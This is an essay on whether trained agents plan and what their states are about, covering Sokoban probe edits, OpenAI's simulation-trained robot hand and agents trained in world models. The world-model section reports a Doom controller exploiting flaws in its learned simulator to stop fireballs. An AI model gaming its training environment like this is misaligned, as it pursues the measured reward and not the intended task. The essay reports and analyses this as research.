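| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box direction, the last column counts a success if the edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. The two figures differ so much because edits seem less likely to work when they would get a box stuck, for example against a wall it would later have to leave. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the grids directly instead of using a probe, and raised the best-case figure for boxes to 86.3%.

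These results make it very hard to regard the box arrows as forecasts that have no effect on what the agent does. They also show why a probe alone can't establish that the network uses the information it represents. A probe can read which box comes next about as well as it can read the agent's direction, yet editing either representation has little effect on the agent's behaviour.

### Davidson and the right kind of cause

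On Davidson's account, an action is intentional if a belief and a "pro-attitude" cause it in the right way. A pro-attitude is a desire or any other way of being in favour of something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why Davidson's account includes causes. Larry goes to Gus the Barber wanting a haircut, but he might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson holds that if Larry went for the haircut, that is because his desire for a haircut was the one that caused him to go.

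The Sokoban puzzles with two routes have the same structure. Both routes are sensible ways to the target, so watching the agent take one doesn't tell us whether a plan was responsible. To find out, we can change the plan and see whether the route changes.

But a desire and belief can cause the movement they would justify without making it intentional. The climber in the first section loosened his hold only because his own thought unnerved him. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the desire and belief cause the movement by an abnormal path. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman does act, but he doesn't kill his victim intentionally.

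The gap between the two kinds of edit in the third layer is good evidence that the content of an edit matters, because random edits upset the network too. Without the random edits for comparison, we couldn't tell whether the other edits worked as in the climber's case, by upsetting the network until it happened to do something else. An electric shock can make a driver swerve to the right even if she had no plan to turn right. Bush and colleagues also counted only cases in which the agent solved the puzzle by the route they had chosen, which excludes cases like that of the wild pigs. They entered only the first step of that route, and the network completed the rest itself.

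The mechanism also supports the claim that the network plans. Taufeeque and colleagues report that activity passes from the grids for the boxes to grids for the agent's own path, and then to grids that hold only its next move. Editing the last grids worked in 99.7% of cases, but this result is the least informative because the edit acts directly on the next move. Edits to the box grids are stronger evidence because they act several stages before the movement.

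The plan also keeps guiding the movement, as many philosophers require of an intention. The network removes each arrow once the agent has made that push, follows the rest of the chain, and redraws the chain if a wall appears. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing in the middle of a bad route, the network usually found a better one and followed it, which an agent driven by something like the climber's nerves would not do.

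Davidson's belief and pro-attitude are harder to find. The connections that extend a chain might count as a belief that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right, and the 2025 paper describes them as part of a learned model of the game. But these connections are the same in every puzzle, much as the link between clearing a cube and stacking on it was a fixed part of SHRDLU's procedures. The pro-attitude would have to favour boxes being on targets, and nobody has isolated a state with that content that researchers could change without changing the rest. Targets start chains, and the edits to the next target had little effect.

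A single arrow seems to function as both a belief and a desire, since it represents a push and helps to cause it. That makes it more like an intention than like either one alone. Davidson came to accept that intentions matter to action and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires.

### Bratman and the work that plans do

Michael Bratman starts from what intentions do for people who have limited time to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a choice between holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach that seem equally attractive. An intention to go to Daytona Beach settles the choice without any judgement that it is better. It rules out plans that conflict with the trip and raises new questions about how to carry it out, such as where to stay. To do this, the intention has to be fairly stable, because there is no point in booking a hotel if you expect to change your mind.

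Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle in which a box could take two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network's memory at first. Within two steps, the one that happened to be slightly stronger had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. So the network has a mechanism for choosing between equally good options, which Bratman says limited agents need.

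One part of the plan also constrains the others. If two boxes are heading for the same target, the network finds another target for one of them. It carries the plan forward instead of making a new one at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by clearing what the 59 grids that hold plans had kept from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the latest view of the board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 grids lowered it by only 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the plan grids still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of grids doesn't explain the difference.

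The agent can push a box down only from the square above it, so a plan for the box must also include a way for the agent to get there. The network copies the planned push into the grids for the agent's own movements, shifted one square up, and then extends a path from the agent to that square. The resulting plan has the same order of means and ends that Anscombe's "Why?" questions bring out. The agent walks left to get above the box, gets above it to push it down, and pushes it down to bring it to the target.

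The network's plans fit Bratman's account less well on stability. In the 2024 experiments, edits could lock the network into one of two equally good plans, but it usually abandoned a worse plan as soon as the editing stopped. A person who has booked a holiday doesn't reconsider it whenever a slightly better offer arrives. But the network has less need to resist reconsidering, because it has no arrangements to undo and can revise a route several times before its next move.

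Having a plan is also different from intending to carry it out. Somebody who solves a chess problem in a newspaper has worked out a series of moves without intending to make them. Bush and colleagues found something similar when they gave the network boards with no agent on them. The chains still formed between boxes and targets, though in some cases they later vanished. The chains alone are therefore not intentions. If they become intentions in ordinary play, it is because they then determine what the agent does.

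### Larger boards and extra boxes

The CoinRun agent learned to go right because the coin was always on the right. Sokoban training offers no such shortcut, since the boxes and targets are in different places in every puzzle. Bush and colleagues found that the network also formed workable plans on boards with five or six boxes, though it had trained only on boards with four.

The original network can't play on a larger board, because the stage that turns its memory into a move accepts only one board size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes. The rest of the network then solved some puzzles three to four times larger in area than those it had trained on. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however long it waited.

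The 2025 paper explains that the network fails because activity fades as a chain gets longer, so the ends never meet. Multiplying the strength of certain connections by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. On the larger boards, then, it had lost some of its ability but was not pursuing something else, the reverse of what happened in CoinRun.

### A box, or squares and directions?

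So far, I have no reason to withhold the word "plan", but it is less clear what the plan is about.

The probes make predictions about squares. An arrow shows which way the next box to leave a square will go, but not which box that will be. Railway points similarly send whichever train comes next to the left. A dispatcher who plans to send the 9:15 to Leeds, by contrast, has a plan about a particular train.

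The game gives the network little reason to track particular boxes. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the network's input is one coloured dot per square, and every box is the same brown. When the agent pushes a box, one brown dot disappears and another appears next to it. Any box can go on any target, so a player could solve every puzzle without knowing which box was which.

Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, say one to the right and a later one down. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network keeps the later direction in a long-term grid until the earlier box has gone, then transfers it to a short-term grid. This keeps the pushes in the correct order without any label for either box.

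The failed attempts to edit which box comes next support the same conclusion, but only weakly. The 2025 paper argues that probes pick up both grids that the network uses and grids that merely correlate with those, so an edit based on such a probe could miss a state that does track a box.

A program can represent a box without giving it a name of its own. In 1987, Philip Agre and David Chapman described Pengi, a program that played an arcade game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, such as the block it was pushing or the bee that was chasing it. When Pengi turned to another block, the same representation stood for the new one. A conventional program would have given every block a name, like SHRDLU's B1, and stored its coordinates.

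People often have intentions of this sort. A host who means to let in whoever is at the door intends something about a person without knowing who it is. The Sokoban arrows pick out a box in a similar way, but by its place, as the box on this square or the box at the start of this chain. In Anscombe's terms, the plan has a material object, because there is a box (or whatever a fictionalist puts in its place) that fits the description. The evidence therefore supports saying that the network plans to push the box on this square to the right, but not yet that it plans something for one particular box wherever that box goes.

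### Evidence that the network tracks one box

Researchers could test whether the network tracks a box as the same box by changing a board's history without changing how it looks. Suppose two boxes could each go equally well to either of two targets, and the network has settled which goes where. The researchers then slide the boxes, one square at a time, until they have swapped places. If the network has kept track of the boxes, each should still go to its original target. If its plan is tied to the squares rather than the boxes, each box should take the other's route. The routes have to be equally good because otherwise the network might work out the best plan again.

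A more direct test would look for a pattern in the memory that stays with one box through all its pushes, even across a square that another box also uses. Editing that pattern should change where the box goes, wherever it stands, without affecting the other boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot yet explain this behaviour, and it would be a good place to start. The agent might return because something in its memory concerns that box, but it could also be following arrows left on the squares ahead of the box.

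Researchers could also change the game so that each box has its own target, and show the network which box goes with which target only on the first step. To do well, a network would have to remember which of several identical boxes was which. Success would show that a network of this design can learn to track a box. The existing networks might still not track boxes, since their version of the game never required it.

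## A robot hand trained on a simulated cube

The agents in the last three sections acted only in software. In 2018, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation, then used it to control a physical robot hand holding a physical block, without changing the network. Since only the policy's surroundings changed, we can ask whether what it was about changed too.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-fingered robot hand whose task was to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Each time the hand succeeded, it received a new target, until it dropped the block or ran out of time. In training, the policy earned reward for every turn towards the target, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the block.

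Training on the physical hand would have been too slow, because this kind of learning takes millions of steps. But the simulation was crude. It modeled the joints as if they were driven directly, whereas tendons move them in the physical hand, and it treated every surface as rigid. Roboticists call such differences the reality gap, and they call using a simulation-trained policy on a physical machine sim-to-real transfer.

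OpenAI dealt with this by training the policy in many inaccurate simulations. At the start of each run, the program picked new values for friction, weight, gravity and other properties. The block could weigh anywhere from half to one and a half times its measured weight. The program also delayed commands, added errors to the readings and nudged the block with small random forces. A policy that works under all these conditions may also work on a physical hand, if the hand's behavior falls roughly within the simulated range. Learning the task this way took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about 3 years in a single fixed simulation, though the computers got through the 100 years in 50 hours.

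| Test | Median rotations in a row, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Simulated block | 50 |
| Physical block | 13 |
| Physical block, wrist locked | 28.5 |
| Physical block, network without memory | 3.5 |
| Physical block, no random variation in training | 0 |
| Physical eight-sided prism, after further training | 5 |

Each result for the physical hand comes from only ten trials, and the trials with the ordinary block ranged from 1 rotation to the full 50. The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, which is why locking the wrist helped. Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulation didn't include. With a ball, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row.

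### The Rubik's cube

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave the same model of hand a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solving program, not the network, worked out the steps to solve the puzzle, and the network had to carry them out. Each step was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

The simulated cube had 26 separate pieces. The researchers had to bevel the pieces' edges because perfectly sharp ones jammed too easily. They used a program to vary the simulation's properties at random instead of trying to match the movement of a physical cube closely. Training began in one simulation, based on measurements of the physical robot, and the program widened the range of each property whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of that range. Over several months the policy accumulated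 roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice.

For the physical test, the researchers chose a sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, which is about as long as a solution needs to be. When sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six trials out of ten and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never finished. The hand could still turn the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although they didn't measure how much each of these hindered it.

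Training in randomised simulations has since become a common method in robotics. In 2023, Ankur Handa and colleagues used it in the DeXtreme project to get a physical four-fingered hand to turn a large cube. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the simulated part of that task to test a method that guides a hand's trial and error with human hand postures. After 2 billion frames, the simulated hand averaged 12.3 successes in a row. Scores in simulation can be a poor guide to physical performance. One policy that Akkaya and colleagues tested averaged 42.5 rotations of a simulated block but 2.7 of a physical one.

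### What the network stores about the block

The connections in OpenAI's networks stayed fixed after training, but the networks had a memory that changed as they worked. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that once the hand had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could predict from the memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Nobody had trained the network to record size. The Rubik's cube policy also stored information about size, but little about weight. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that weight matters less when a hand flips a cube slowly than when it tosses a block.

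The memory also affected the hand's performance. In simulation, the first flip of a Rubik's cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the flips slowed again for a while. This is weaker evidence than the edits to the Sokoban network's arrows, because wiping a memory removes everything in it. A better test would change only the record of the cube's size and check whether the fingers opened wider.

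These states can be wrong, unlike SHRDLU's record of where its blocks were. OpenAI's program kept the true position of the simulated cube and passed the policy a version with errors added. So even inside the simulation, the cube's actual position differed from the one the policy received.

On the physical robot, the policy receives numbers in the same format as in simulation, but from a different source. A second network estimates the cube's position from camera images. The policy's outputs, which used to change other numbers in a program, now drive motors. If a state in the policy concerned the size of a simulated cube during training, one can ask whether it now concerns the size of a plastic one.

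### Meaning that depends on selection

Teleosemantics seems well suited to this question because it ties what a state is about to the selection that shaped it, which here means training. On Ruth Millikan's version, we look at whatever uses the state to guide behaviour and ask what had to be true for that use to succeed in the past. For example, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Their ancestors benefited from diving only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even when there is none.

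Fred Dretske gave learning the main role in his account of representation and action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of this correlation. According to Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action.

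Butlin objects that these conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into categories, learned to output "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned this because of the correlation. By Dretske's standard AlexNet would be an agent, though it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, that is, producing an output because it leads to a situation from which more reward is available. A system can learn this only if its outputs affect what it receives next and its training takes account of that.

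OpenAI's robot contains both kinds of network. The vision network learned to estimate a cube's position from pictures labelled with the correct position, and its estimates had no effect on the next picture. The control policy learned to lift a finger off the cube and put it down somewhere better, which brings no reward until the cube turns. So on Butlin's account the policy is an agent, though a minimal one, and the vision network is not. The policy also seems to be both artificial and a product of learning. Dretske once wrote that nothing could be both, and that genuine artificial intelligence was therefore impossible.

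This makes it plausible that the policy has states with content, but it doesn't settle what the content is. Philosophers have long had the same problem with a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies. The frog's state might represent flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving, since all of these were present when snapping helped its ancestors. According to Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, theories that base content on a system's past have persistent difficulty assigning a state one definite content while also allowing that the state is sometimes mistaken.

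### Simulated cubes, physical cubes or a common pattern

On the most literal reading of the policy's history, its states represent simulated cubes, because every reward that shaped the network came from handling one. This reading can stand even though the policy can't tell a simulated cube from a physical one. The frog can't tell a fly from a pellet either, and Millikan's theory doesn't require it to.

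If the policy's states still represent simulated cubes after the move to a physical hand, then the policy misrepresents every physical cube it handles, and the mistake never does any harm. A frog that swallows a lead pellet gets no food, so its mistake explains why its behaviour failed. But the hand that turned a physical block 50 times in a row would have been just as mistaken as the hand that dropped it after one turn. Counting both as errors doesn't help to explain why one trial went well and the other badly, and explaining such differences is much of the reason for attributing representations.

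Alternatively, the policy's states may have represented physical cubes all along. A smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke even before it is exposed to any, because people designed it for that. OpenAI wanted a policy for a physical hand and based the simulation on measurements of one. But if only the designers' purpose connects the policy with physical cubes, its states have the same derived aboutness as a road sign. The CoinRun agent is also a reason not to infer the content of a policy's states from its makers' purpose.

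There is a better argument for physical cubes. Akkaya and colleagues report that the 2018 work depended on repeatedly adjusting the random variation and checking the results on the robot. Researchers thus kept the training setups whose policies could handle physical blocks and abandoned others. This was a kind of selection that depended partly on physical blocks. It was coarse, but so is natural selection, which acts on whole animals rather than on their separate states.

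How much this argument shows depends on how the laboratory worked, and the 2019 method was meant to make most of the checking unnecessary. On this argument, if two laboratories produced identical networks but only one had ever tried its earlier versions on a robot, the two networks would represent different things. A committed teleosemanticist can accept this, but the content of the policy's states would then depend on events that left no trace in the policy.

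The remaining option is that the states represent whatever fits a pattern common to simulated and physical cubes. The random variation in training supports this. By the end, the simulated Rubik's cubes ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres across, and gravity ranged from well below the Earth's to well above it. A state that was useful only with one particular cube would have added little to the reward. But the cubes shared a pattern in how they shifted and turned when fingers pushed them. If training selected the states for fitting that pattern, this explains how the policy can represent both simulated and physical cubes correctly when they fit the pattern, and how it can still make errors, such as treating a small cube as a large one.

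One might object that the cubes themselves have no such pattern. A simulated cube has no mass, only a number that stands for mass, and nothing in the computer pushes it. The two cases instead share a relation between the commands the policy sends and the readings it gets back. So perhaps the states are only about the readings.

That seems too quick, because something makes the readings change as they do in each setting. It is a lump of plastic in the laboratory and a data structure, or whatever a fictionalist would put in its place, in the simulation. The policy can be directed at the thing in its grip without representing what it is made of. In Anscombe's terms, the intentional object stays the same when OpenAI connects the policy to the robot, but the material object changes. This is the most plausible of the three interpretations, although the policy's history doesn't require us to accept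 it.

### Brains in vats, slow switching and Swampman

Teleosemantics is a form of externalism, the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside them, such as their surroundings or their past. Externalists have devised several thought experiments in which only these outside things differ and everything internal stays the same. The transferred policy is unusually close to a real example.

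Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. He argued that when this brain thinks there is a tree in front of it, it isn't thinking about trees, because it has never had any causal contact with them. At most it is thinking about whatever in the computer produces its experiences. Putnam's argument implies that the policy's states were about parts of a program during training. They could come to be about physical cubes only through causal contact, which begins when light from a cube reaches the robot's cameras.

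But Putnam stipulated that the vat and its computer came about by chance, so nobody who had seen a tree wrote the program. OpenAI's programmers had seen cubes and measured a physical hand. One could argue that this connected the policy with physical cubes from the start, much as a long chain of writers lets people think about Cleopatra. The comparison is weak, though, because each writer meant to pass on something about Cleopatra, while the policy received only readings, with no indication that they stood for anything else.

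Tyler Burge considered what happens to the thoughts of somebody who moves to a different environment. Suppose somebody carries a woman in her sleep to a planet just like Earth, except that a different liquid fills its lakes and taps. On her first morning there, her thoughts about "water" are still about the liquid at home. After years of drinking the local liquid and talking about it with her new neighbours, she has thoughts about that liquid, although she never notices a change. Philosophers call this slow switching.

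Slow switching predicts that the policy's states are about simulated cubes in the first physical trials and about physical cubes later on. But the policy's connections stay fixed while it works and its memory resets with each trial, so a year of turning physical cubes does not lastingly change it. If a switch requires a lasting change in the thinker, the policy will never switch. If a long history of handling the new objects is enough, a copy that has turned physical cubes for a year would have states about physical cubes, but an identical copy installed this morning would not.

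Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of his body. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and greets his friends. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise them, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by his words, because he never learned them. Similarly, a network whose weights matched the trained policy's by accident would turn cubes just as well, but on Davidson's view none of its states would be about cubes. Dretske's and Millikan's theories imply much the same, and many critics consider this a reason to reject those theories.

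Unlike Swampman, OpenAI's policy has learned something. The robot runs a copy of the policy that was trained in simulation, whereas nothing connects Swampman with Davidson's past. But the policy's training included no physical cubes. So on Davidson's view, the policy doesn't recognise the cube in its first physical trial, even though it handles the cube well, just as Swampman doesn't recognise Davidson's friends.

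All these views are compatible with the same finger movements, so further trials with the robot could not decide between them. They also differ less than they seem to about the cube on the palm. An externalist who says the policy's states still concern simulated cubes can agree that the hand is turning a physical cube and that this cube's position now guides the hand.

### Harnad's reply to Powers

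Stevan Harnad, who argued that symbols like SHRDLU's mean something only to the people who interpret them, discussed a transfer like this one long before anyone achieved it with a robot hand. He thinks symbols have meaning of their own only if they are grounded, which requires that the system itself can deal with the things they stand for. His standard is the Total Turing Test, which requires a robot to be able to do everything a person can do with the objects around it. The computer scientist David Powers suggested a virtual version, with a simulated robot in a simulated world.

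In *Harnad responds*, Harnad grants that if a nearly omniscient programmer's simulation anticipated everything relevant, virtual testing alone could in principle produce a complete blueprint for a successful robot. He considers this very unlikely, and he denies that one could then unplug the virtual robot from its virtual world and plug it into the real one, any more than one could do this with a virtual planet. He argues that only a physical robot built from that blueprint would be grounded, because "virtual grounding is not grounding any more than virtual transduction is transduction". Transduction is the conversion of something physical, such as light, into a signal.

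OpenAI's researchers seem to have done what Harnad said was impossible when they connected the same network they had trained in simulation to the physical world. They did this without an omniscient programmer, by training the network on many inaccurate simulations. Harnad's comparison with planets doesn't support his claim here, because a simulated planet has no output that could move a physical planet, while a control policy produces commands that one can send to a motor as easily as to a simulation.

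He could reply that the network was never the whole robot. OpenAI had to add cameras, a fingertip-tracking system and the hand itself, and these do all the transduction. The trained network would then count as an unusually detailed part of the blueprint. This description is reasonable, and it fits the earlier conclusion that the policy's states came to be about a physical object only when the researchers connected the policy to the hardware. But it makes the dispute partly about what to call the robot.

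In *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*, Harnad (1995) requires a robot to sort, name and describe objects as well as handle them, on a human scale, and holds that success at a toy task shows nothing about minds. Even the physical hand, whose policy needed further training to turn a prism, falls far short of this standard. That shortfall is a good reason to deny that the hand understands what a cube is. It is a weaker reason to deny that any of the hand's states is about the cube in its grip, unless only a mind like ours can have states that are about something.

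### Generalising from simulated people

Results from simulations may not carry over to the world as generally as the robot hand's success might suggest. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues argue in *Virtually Impossible* that they don't carry over for simulated humans, which some researchers want to use to test theories about real ones. Simulated and real humans would have to be sufficiently alike in how they select actions, their environments and bodily experience, their evolutionary and personal histories, their social and cultural surroundings, and the institutions they rely on. Kugele and colleagues think nobody can currently establish any of these similarities.

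They compare a nineteenth-century pocket watch with a picture of one on a screen, whose hands a short program moves at the correct speed. The program copies the movement of the hands perfectly but can't be used to predict what happens when the spring is tighter or the watch falls into water. In OpenAI's experiments, the same network was used in the simulation and on the physical hand, so nobody had to infer from similar behaviour that it worked in a similar way. The simulated cube was more like the watch on the screen. It and the simulated hand matched the physical ones only in the respects the programmers had thought of, which did not include the screw hole.

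According to Kugele and colleagues, researchers must either simulate everything about the world or defend what they leave out. Random variation is one defence. A policy that works across a wide range of frictions and unexplained pushes will probably also work despite many details that nobody modelled. This works because friction is a number, and a wide enough range is likely to include the physical value. A judge's decision, to take one of their examples, depends on laws, precedents and other people's expectations, and nobody knows how to vary these at random so that the range includes an actual court. The success of a policy in turning physical cubes is therefore little reason to expect that a simulated judge would transfer to a real court.

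Kugele and colleagues also complain that simulated environments provide little besides vision. People who touch a table feel one smooth thing, although several kinds of receptor in the skin contribute. OpenAI's hand has touch sensors, but the researchers withheld the readings from the policy because they were hard to simulate. To the policy, a cube has no texture and is an object with a position and an orientation, which the hand can turn or drop.

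### Whether the move changes the kind of action

The policy's performance fell from 50 rotations in simulation to 13 on the physical robot. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues put the 2018 policy back on the robot, after changes to the equipment, and it managed a median of 2. That was about as large a proportional loss as the first, though both set-ups were physical. In both cases, the loss seems to have depended on how much the new conditions differed from those in training, so the first drop does not show that simulated and physical action differ in kind.

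The policy's goal also appears to have carried over from simulation to the physical hand. The hand sometimes turned the wrong face of the Rubik's cube, but the best policies usually turned it back and then continued with the step set by the solving program. The policy lost some skill but kept to its task, as the Sokoban network did on larger boards.

Suppose someone says that the physical hand intends to turn the top face. The states that guide it also guided the simulated hand, and in the same way, so nothing inside the policy justifies denying the simulated hand the same intention. Anyone who denies it would have to point to the policy's surroundings or its past, as the externalists do, and its past is much the same in both cases.

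The policy's success with a physical hand does not show that the simulated hand had turned anything during its 13,000 years of practice, because gripping and turning a cube take an actual hand. A virtual Rubik's cube, however, really is solved once each face has a single colour, just as a virtual checkmate is a checkmate. OpenAI used an ordinary program to work out the solution, and that program would have found the same steps for a virtual or physical cube. The network's job was to grip and turn the cube, which it had not done before the researchers connected it to a physical hand.

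## Agents trained inside a learned model of a world

OpenAI's engineers wrote the simulation of the hand and the cube themselves. Researchers can instead train a neural network, called a world model, to simulate some other environment from recordings of it, and let an agent practise in that simulation. The world model replaces the "step" command by predicting what the agent will observe after each action. No programmer decides which objects a world model contains, so it is harder to say what an agent practising in one is acting on.

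### Monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player's character. The score is the number of time steps the character survives, up to 2,100, which is about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned from the recordings to compress each picture into a code of 64 numbers. A second network, M, learned to estimate

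*P*(next code, death | current code, move, *h*),

which is how likely each possible next picture is, and how likely the character is to die, given the current picture, the agent's move and M's memory of the run so far, *h*.

To let the agent practise in M, a program picks the next code at random according to M's probabilities and feeds it back into M as if it had come from Doom. Repeating this produces a playable game that contains none of Doom's software. M had learned from the recordings that walls stop the character and how fireballs travel. The agent didn't need pictures because it could work from the codes.

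The controller, the part of the agent that chooses moves, has only 1,088 adjustable weights and computes each move as a weighted sum of the code and *h*. An evolutionary procedure tried many sets of weights inside M and favoured those that let the agent survive longest.

In some runs of early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters in M, the learned model, from firing any fireballs. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could move to extinguish it. These tricks don't work in Doom itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". Ha and Schmidhuber explain that M only approximates the game and sometimes breaks its rules. The controller also receives M's hidden state, *h*, which is like letting a player look into the game engine's memory for weaknesses to exploit.

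They made such tricks harder by adding randomness. A setting called the temperature determines how often the program picks a less likely continuation.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest settings, the agent was nearly perfect in the model and no better than random in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at 0.10 the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does, so that agent didn't need the fireball trick and had no opportunity to learn about fireballs. At 1.15, the model was harder than Doom because its fireballs moved less predictably. The agent trained there did better in Doom than in the model, even though M could not keep track of how many monsters there were.

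### Minecraft from other people's recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a world of blocks. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players and records of their mouse and keyboard actions, and did not play the game itself during training.

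Training had three stages. First, a network learned to predict the next frames of the video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The researchers then extended the network to imitate what players did in 20 tasks and to predict when a task had succeeded. In the last stage, the agent practised inside the model, starting from moments in the recordings, and training made actions that led to more predicted reward more likely.

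The researchers took two precautions against the kind of problem that arose in Doom. They penalised the agent for straying too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. They also trained the model to predict frames from an ordinary sample of the recordings, because a sample rich in successes might have led it to generate success too readily.

The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in Minecraft itself, in 1,000 one-hour games, using a fixed series of prompts to specify each task. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of language and images, learned only by imitation and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. Dreamer 4's predecessor did better at finding diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*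 (2023) reports that every agent trained in Minecraft found them, but these agents learned by acting in the game itself and had simplified commands for making tools.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model, attempting 16 tasks such as digging a pit and riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft, which tended to fill in whole structures after the player had placed a few blocks. In another experiment, the model was trained on video with key presses from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but on video alone from the game's other two dimensions, which look very different. Its predictions of what key presses do in those dimensions still improved 76% to 80% as much as they would have if all the video had come with key presses, so it had learned something about movement that was not tied to particular scenery. Its main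 weakness is memory, since it draws on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into other items.

### SIMA 2 and worlds made to order

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini, the company's language model. The agent receives the screen image and produces keyboard and mouse commands, along with written reasoning and remarks to the user. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing games, and then by trial and error on tasks whose results a program could check. The recordings contain no reasoning, so a larger Gemini model wrote reasoning to match a small number of them.

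The written reasoning seems to affect what SIMA 2 does. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this must be the red house down the street, and went there. In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced players, although it still struggled with combat. Without game training, the Gemini model it is based on completed only 3.2% of the tasks.

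The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft, which they had kept out of its game training. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. People new to Minecraft succeeded at about 19% of a sample of these tasks on their first attempt, but the team warns against comparing people and agents closely, because people tended to run out of time while agents explored badly. SIMA 2 has a short memory and has trouble with long tasks and precise movements. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, thinks the real world is "both harder and easier than video games", so success in one may be weak evidence of success in the other.

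The team then placed SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces a photorealistic scene from text or a picture and responds to a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, yet it could find its way to landmarks in these worlds. To let it practise, the team had one Gemini model propose tasks and another score videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. Practice in generated cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, raised its scores on nearly all of those tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in generated natural scenes where it hadn't practised. The scoring model came from the same model family as SIMA 2, though the team had adjusted its scoring to match people's preferences on a small set of videos.

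Google DeepMind announced Genie 3's successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and a Gemini model plans steps and checks frames. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* reports that details still drift and that objects abruptly change or vanish. It also warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation, as the Doom controller did.

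### Three things the agent could be after

When Dreamer 4 practises chopping down a tree, its aim, if it has one, could be about the tree in the world model, the trees in Minecraft or the real trees that Minecraft's blocks depict.

The first two differ where the model represents the game inaccurately. A trainee pilot who discovers that the simulator lets planes fly through mountains won't practise doing so, because she is concerned with real planes. Similarly, an agent concerned with Doom's monsters would give up the fireball trick once it had evidence that the trick fails in Doom. The controller never had such evidence, because it was trained entirely inside M. A fairer test, the author's own suggestion, would let an agent practise in a model but reward it only for occasional games in Doom. If it stopped practising whatever failed there, that would suggest its aims concerned the game.

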